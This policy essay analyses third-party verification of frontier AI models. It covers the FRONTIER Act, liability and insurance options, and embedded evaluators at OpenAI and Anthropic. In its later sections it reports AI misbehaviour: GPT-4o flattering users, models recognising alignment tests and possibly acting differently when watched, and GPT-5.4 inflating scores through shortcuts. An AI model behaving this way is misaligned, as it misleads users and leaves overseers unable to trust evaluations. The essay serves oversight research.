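But the outcomes that matter most are rare. Suppose the clients of a strict verifier have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a lenient one have a 2% chance. Over five years, the first group has a 95% chance of causing no catastrophe, and the second has a 90% chance. So the government would usually have to tell the two verifiers apart by examining their work, which takes the expertise that supporters say the government lacks.

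### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model |
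| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Have an outside firm audit every year whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a serious weakness because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed halved every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 4 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as dangerous but no longer count as a frontier model.

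### How verification would work

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that its plan was adequate and that it was independent of the AI industry.

The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

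This standard leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year but could cause a disaster that kills a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the disaster would cost $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 a year would calculate an expected annual loss of $1 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 would calculate $100 billion and fail it. Honest experts could easily differ that much because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out, it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

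The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This improves on the arrangement at Boeing, where representatives were expected to settle their doubts inside the company first. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and the Under Secretary could review whether the redactions went too far.

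A bad report would not by itself stop a developer from using a model. The developer would have to explain how it planned to handle the recommended corrections, and the Under Secretary's regulations would determine when corrections are compulsory. Refusing the verifier access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short of the standard. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. It could also lead them to recommend every correction they can think of, and developers might then overlook the serious ones, much as doctors start to ignore drug warnings when there are too many.

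The bill would largely protect verifiers, but not developers, from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is understandable, because few firms would take the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would risk only its licence and reputation.

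The bill requires the firms that audit large developers each year to demonstrate competence, but not to hold a licence. Audits could therefore start without waiting for licensing rules or for enough firms to be licensed. But the government would have no licence to revoke if an auditor were careless, whereas the Election Assistance Commission could at least bar Ciber from approving new voting machines.

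### Who would choose and pay the verifier

The developer would choose its verifier. For the yearly audits of large developers, the bill bans auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the result. It does not repeat these rules for licensed verifiers, but leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, which must at least require them to report their funding sources and check the independence of their staff and leaders.

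The bill also has no rule against a developer replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. The regulations could add one, but it wouldn't address verifiers' financial dependence on their largest clients. Probably only a handful of companies would be in the top tier, so even a formally independent verifier might get a third or more of its income from one of them and find that client very hard to lose. The Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on the verifiers' independence, which might at least make the problem visible.

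### New models under the act

Nobody would have to approve a new model before its release. The developer would publish its own report, including its risk assessments, by the release date, and the verifier would do its review later.

Suppose the verifier submits a favourable report on 1 March and the developer releases a new model on 1 April. The next regular report is not due until 1 September. If the verifier concludes on 10 April that the new model has invalidated its March findings, it has until 17 April to report this. The developer then has a week to reply, and the verifier has another week to judge the reply. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary by 8 May, and people could be using the model the whole time.

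If the risk were catastrophic and imminent, the verifier would instead have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 13 April. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

This is much faster than the queue for encryption modules, where Intel and Amazon waited months for a reviewer. But it depends on the verifier noticing the problem after release. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment when a model changes substantially, but would not have to.

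### Timing, money and prospects

The act would be slow to affect the largest developers. If Congress brought it into force on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. Even if a verifier got its licence that day, developers would have until 30 June 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028. If no firm qualified for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin.

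The bill also provides no money for licensing, since its fees cover only a public register of developers. Congress would need to fund the licensing office separately. Otherwise, the office could have to supervise technical work with a small staff, as the Election Assistance Commission has had to do.

In September the bill was still with two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that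 Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. By early December there was no sign that the bill had become law.

### The earlier draft

Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader draft in June, the Great American AI Act. It would have had the director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The draft would also have given the centre $100 million a year for three years and let it charge verifiers and developers fees, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

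The draft would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption and strengthened the auditing rules, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill. The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied and published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

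The FRONTIER Act would still stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

### State measures and the value of a certificate in court

Connecticut has gone furthest, with an AI law enacted in spring 2026 that sets up a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely, according to AI Frontiers.

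California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, offered developers more. Developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general would have gained protection against tort claims (lawsuits over harm). The bill failed this session. Virginia has directed a state commission to study the verifier model. The FRONTIER Act would partly displace New York's frontier-safety law, the RAISE Act.

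The federal bill bars states only from imposing new obligations, so it would probably not affect Connecticut's pilot if certification there remains voluntary. But it could block a state law that required frontier developers to hire a verifier to check for catastrophic risk.

The two kinds of legal benefit could lead to very different results. Suppose an AI agent drains a customer's bank account because a developer with a valid certificate ignored a known fault. If the certificate is only evidence of care, the customer can still argue that the developer knew about the fault. A full shield could end the case before anyone considered that argument.

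A liability shield also makes lenient verifiers more attractive. If every approved verifier's certificate gives the same protection, a developer has no legal reason to pay for a stricter verifier. The developers with the most to fear from lawsuits would gain the most from a certificate, so the shield could attract careless applicants like those Edelman found among websites with privacy seals. Courts can partly correct for this when a certificate counts only as evidence, because a lawyer can ask how thorough the verifier was.

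### Making insurers bear the risk

An essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would choose and pay the firms that judge them. The trial in Gujarat gives this objection some support, although it changed several things besides payment. The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully and charge dangerous developers more.

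This is a better incentive than a verifier's fee, but it works only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, while society's is $100 million. The insurer has no financial reason to spend $5 million a year preventing the disaster, even though society would benefit by much more than that. Raising the limit would help, but some losses would be too large for any insurer to pay.

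Insurers also need data on past losses to set their prices, and there have been few or no AI catastrophes. An insurer could charge far too little for years and look successful until the first claim arrived. Insurance might therefore work best for smaller, more frequent harms, such as mistakes by customer-service agents. It also depends on people being able to sue, so a state that shielded certified developers from liability would leave their insurers with much less risk.

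### Assigning verifiers through a clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors. Because the body would assign auditors, a developer could not reward a friendly one with more business, and new auditing firms could enter the market without first winning over a large client.

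The opt-in is a weak point because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. Congress could solve this by making participation a condition of the FRONTIER Act's verification duty. Assigning auditors also requires more than one or two competent ones to choose from.

A federal clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at a Commerce Department centre for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses verifiers. An administration could send lenient auditors to developers it favoured and harsh ones to developers it disliked. Assigning auditors by public lottery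 would make this harder.

### Limiting the search for a lenient verifier

Congress could instead let developers choose their verifiers but make it harder to shop around. The record British MPs proposed for medical implants would also suit AI. Every developer would have to report each verifier it approached, and a verifier that lost a client would tell the Under Secretary why. This would cost little and could be included in the regulations the FRONTIER Act already requires.

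A record of when developers change verifiers would not catch a developer that picked the most lenient firm at the start. It might also discourage reasonable changes, such as leaving a verifier that lacked the skills to test a new kind of model. Fixed terms of, say, three years would keep a developer from dismissing a verifier after one unfavorable report, but the verifier would still have a reason to please the developer in order to win the next contract.

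Repeat assessments would address leniency more directly. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, but it does not require regular repeats or a different verifier. If the Under Secretary picked some reports at random and gave a second firm the same access, a verifier could not count on a lenient report going unexamined. But the second firm might be lenient too if it hoped to win the developer as a client, so the government would need to pay it and perhaps bar it from working for that developer for some years.

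## What carries over to frontier models

A verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act would judge a developer's precautions, while a voting-machine laboratory examines one fixed version of a system. Either approach alone would miss a lot with a frontier model. The same model can answer patients' questions, write a bank's software and help its developer train the next model, and the developer may replace it within months.

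### Weights, product or developer

A trained model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Weights are easy to identify. A certifier could record a digital fingerprint of the file and check later that the vendor still runs the same one, much as officials can compare a voting machine's software with the deposited copy. But people use weights through other software, which developers call a harness, that supplies instructions, tools, memory and rules for retrying failed steps.

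OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains how much the harness can change a test result. In simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better when its harness condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of it. In another set of exercises, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A laboratory that stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated the model even if it followed its procedure perfectly.

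The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $50 (both figures are invented). A tester who tries ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing no success, but a criminal who keeps trying would spend an average of $2,500 per success. OpenAI suggests that evaluators report this expected cost as well as the success rate.

It also asks them to state which claim a test supports. A tester comparing two models should give both the same tools and budget, while one measuring the best a model can do should use the strongest setup a capable user could build. OpenAI has some interest in this advice, since it wants evaluators to include a run through Codex, its own coding tool, but the UK institute's result also supports it.

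Safeguards can also fail while the weights stay the same. A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap it had missed for 11 months in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. A certificate for the weights would not have covered the classifier.

The lesson from hospital records systems, where a drug database scored far worse in use than with every warning enabled, therefore applies even more strongly to frontier models. To be useful to a hospital, a certificate has to cover the product with its tools and settings. It would still miss other risks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a company can use a model to help build its successor before the public has heard of the model. Only an examination of the developer would cover that use.

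### Updates

Certifying a voting machine takes from six months to more than a year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Fable 5.2 was available by November. If a six-month certification of Fable 5 had begun on release day, it would have ended on 9 December, after the newer version was available. A customer could keep using the certified version if the vendor still offered it, but would miss improvements, including any security fixes.

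Some updates change a model's behaviour without changing its name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, reports that the company's usual tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had probably contributed to the sycophancy.

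A certifier running the same tests would have passed the update too. The case also qualifies the earlier argument for checking outcomes in use, since the check has to measure the right outcome. Leapfrog's hospital test worked because it measured whether the software caught dangerous drug orders. OpenAI had measured whether people liked the answers, and because people often like flattery, flattering answers could score well.

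However, frontier models are easier to fix than the older products when they run on the vendor's own servers. OpenAI could start replacing the faulty version of its model within three days, while Georgia's officials put off a voting-machine update for well over a year. OpenAI could not have done this if customers had downloaded the model's weights.

A certifier could treat different changes in different ways, for example:

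| Change | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| Return to a version that already passed | Allow it immediately and tell customers |
| Block a newly discovered attack | Release it immediately, then check for new faults and wrongly refused requests |
| Retrain for a task with known answers | Approve in advance, with limits on errors and a secret test set |
| Add new tools, or let the model act without a person's approval | Review the product again |
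| Change what the training rewards | Repeat the behaviour tests and let experts explore freely |
| Replace the underlying model | Carry out a full new review |

The FDA's plans for approving changes in advance are suited to retraining a model on a task such as finding misplaced feeding tubes. They would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, because nobody had set a limit on it.

The vendor alone should not decide how large a change is, since New York's medical examiner and Boeing both got this wrong. A certifier could run the old and new versions on the same 5,000 secret prompts and start a review if the answers differed too much. This would catch broad changes in behaviour but often miss rare ones. If an update changed the answer to one prompt in 10,000, the comparison would have about a 61% chance of missing it.

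Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mix for auditing whole developers. Auditors would examine governance and other slow-changing matters periodically, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change constantly.

### Models that recognise a test

If the government's allegations are true, someone at eClinicalWorks decided to type 16 drug codes into its program to pass a test. A frontier model may behave differently in a test without anyone at the vendor wanting it to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

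OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose. The model understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release, but it still answered almost every question correctly. However, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples with this incentive and in none of those without it. The model's behaviour in the test is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5 would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

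Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of 100 ordinary situations, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects nothing, 100 test situations have a 63% chance of exposing the problem. If it suspects a test in 96 of them, only the other four can expose it, and the chance falls to 4%. This is the worst case. For any particular model, the drop could be anywhere from zero to this, and a tester usually can't tell how large it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

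Models can also inflate their scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by taking shortcuts instead of doing the work, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

Keeping tests secret protects less with frontier models than it would with drug codes, because a model may recognise a test it has never seen. Penalties also work less directly. A large fine might have deterred eClinicalWorks from cheating, but it can only push a frontier model's vendor to look harder for behaviour the vendor never intended.

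Evaluators can respond by reading a model's reasoning, which OpenAI has let METR and Apollo do since GPT-5. That helps only as long as the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Evaluators can also examine records of ordinary use, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

### No agreed standard and few examiners

Certifiers would start with hardly any agreed requirements for a general-purpose model's behaviour, because no accepted document defines safe behaviour as precisely as a standard defines an encryption algorithm's output. OpenAI's playbook covers what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, but it leaves open how outsiders should test a model for unwanted aims or tendencies. Users and expert testers disagreed about the same behaviour in GPT-4o. MCAS showed that a product can meet its requirements and still be dangerous if those requirements are wrong.

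Also, few people could judge the results. METR's recent study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks (about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That was for one question at one company, and it was more than twice the work two researchers needed to break into Georgia's voting touchscreens. METR is also one of the four groups assessing OpenAI, so a lottery that assigned evaluators to developers would have few evaluators to choose from.

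Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit body to supervise them. The government would approve that body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Election Assistance Commission has a similar power over laboratories but cannot use it when it has no commissioners. A body supervising AI auditors would therefore need rules that keep it working through political disputes.

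### Evaluators inside the companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues classed the best existing practice as AAL-1, the first of their four assurance levels, and recommended that level as the minimum for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider a broader range of its risks. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would carry out such audits, so they know the work but also have a stake in the proposal.

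Since then, two leading developers have let evaluators in. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, whose terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments | Anthropic can redact confidential information but cannot block a report |
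| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only this run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
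| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Anthropic's new terms are better than its old ones. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they had worked under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. They had seen only the company's internal version of its report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers know this only because METR told them.

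OpenAI's scheme has drawn more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the scheme and its choice of evaluators but considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge.

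Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months examining the training, testing and internal use of models at OpenAI. Within weeks, in December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

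Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its evaluation publicly. Without it, buyers might have read a narrow report as an assessment of the whole company. But that right doesn't give Apollo access, and OpenAI can still decide how much an evaluator sees.

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, which removes the motive that distorted the audits in Gujarat. But they still depend on the companies for access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish a harsh report. Apollo's public complaint suggests that this pressure is not overwhelming.

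### METR and the August risk report

The clearest test of such an outside check so far is METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

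METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

An outside check caught a misleading statement that mattered for a safety threshold. This was a weaker success than when laboratories found flaws in encryption modules. The statement was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, and METR found the problem by comparing Anthropic's public statement with what the company had written privately. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models, so it could hardly have found an unknown fault in one of them. The correction also came 12 weeks after the report, which is a long time when a model can be replaced in five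 months.

METR's estimate is uncertain too. In a separate study, it concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main benchmark analysis gave a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. The case that the August wording misled readers therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's non-public figures, which METR could see.

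### What redaction costs

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This concern is serious, because a safety check that speeds up a race would partly defeat its purpose. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

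Outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis from the published version the way engineers repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat. METR says readers have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

METR got the right to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the VotingWorks test report got less information than this.

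A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing any secrets. Someone other than the company's managers could also receive the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is meant to be independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the same organisation. Under the FRONTIER Act, full reports would go to a government official. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Congress should ask to see METR's.

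### Narrow uses, developers or no certificate yet

Experience with the older regimes best supports certifying narrow professional uses with known right answers, such as finding collapsed lungs on X-rays. The certificate could name the model version, tools and settings. But it wouldn't cover doctors at the same hospital who may also ask a general chatbot about a patient, and no collection of narrow certificates would show whether thieves could steal the underlying model.

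Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the developer, and METR's work at Anthropic supports them, since no product test would have revealed how fast the company's research was speeding up. But present methods are far from adequate to support a pass or fail verdict on a whole developer. Such a verdict could also mislead buyers about individual products, as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can.

The case for waiting to certify is strongest for general good behaviour. There is no agreed standard, models often detect signs that they are being tested, and a certificate would make tests that experts still dispute look official. Evaluators could instead publish dated reports on particular versions, as NIST does for forensic tools, and let readers judge the results.

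Waiting also carries a risk, because hospitals and agencies are buying these products now and, without a better certificate, may rely on one that covers only a vendor's paperwork. Voluntary reports leave the developer in control of access, as Apollo's dispute with OpenAI shows. A government could require access and dated public reports without requiring a certificate. It could later add a pass mark for the tests that turn out to predict how models behave in use.
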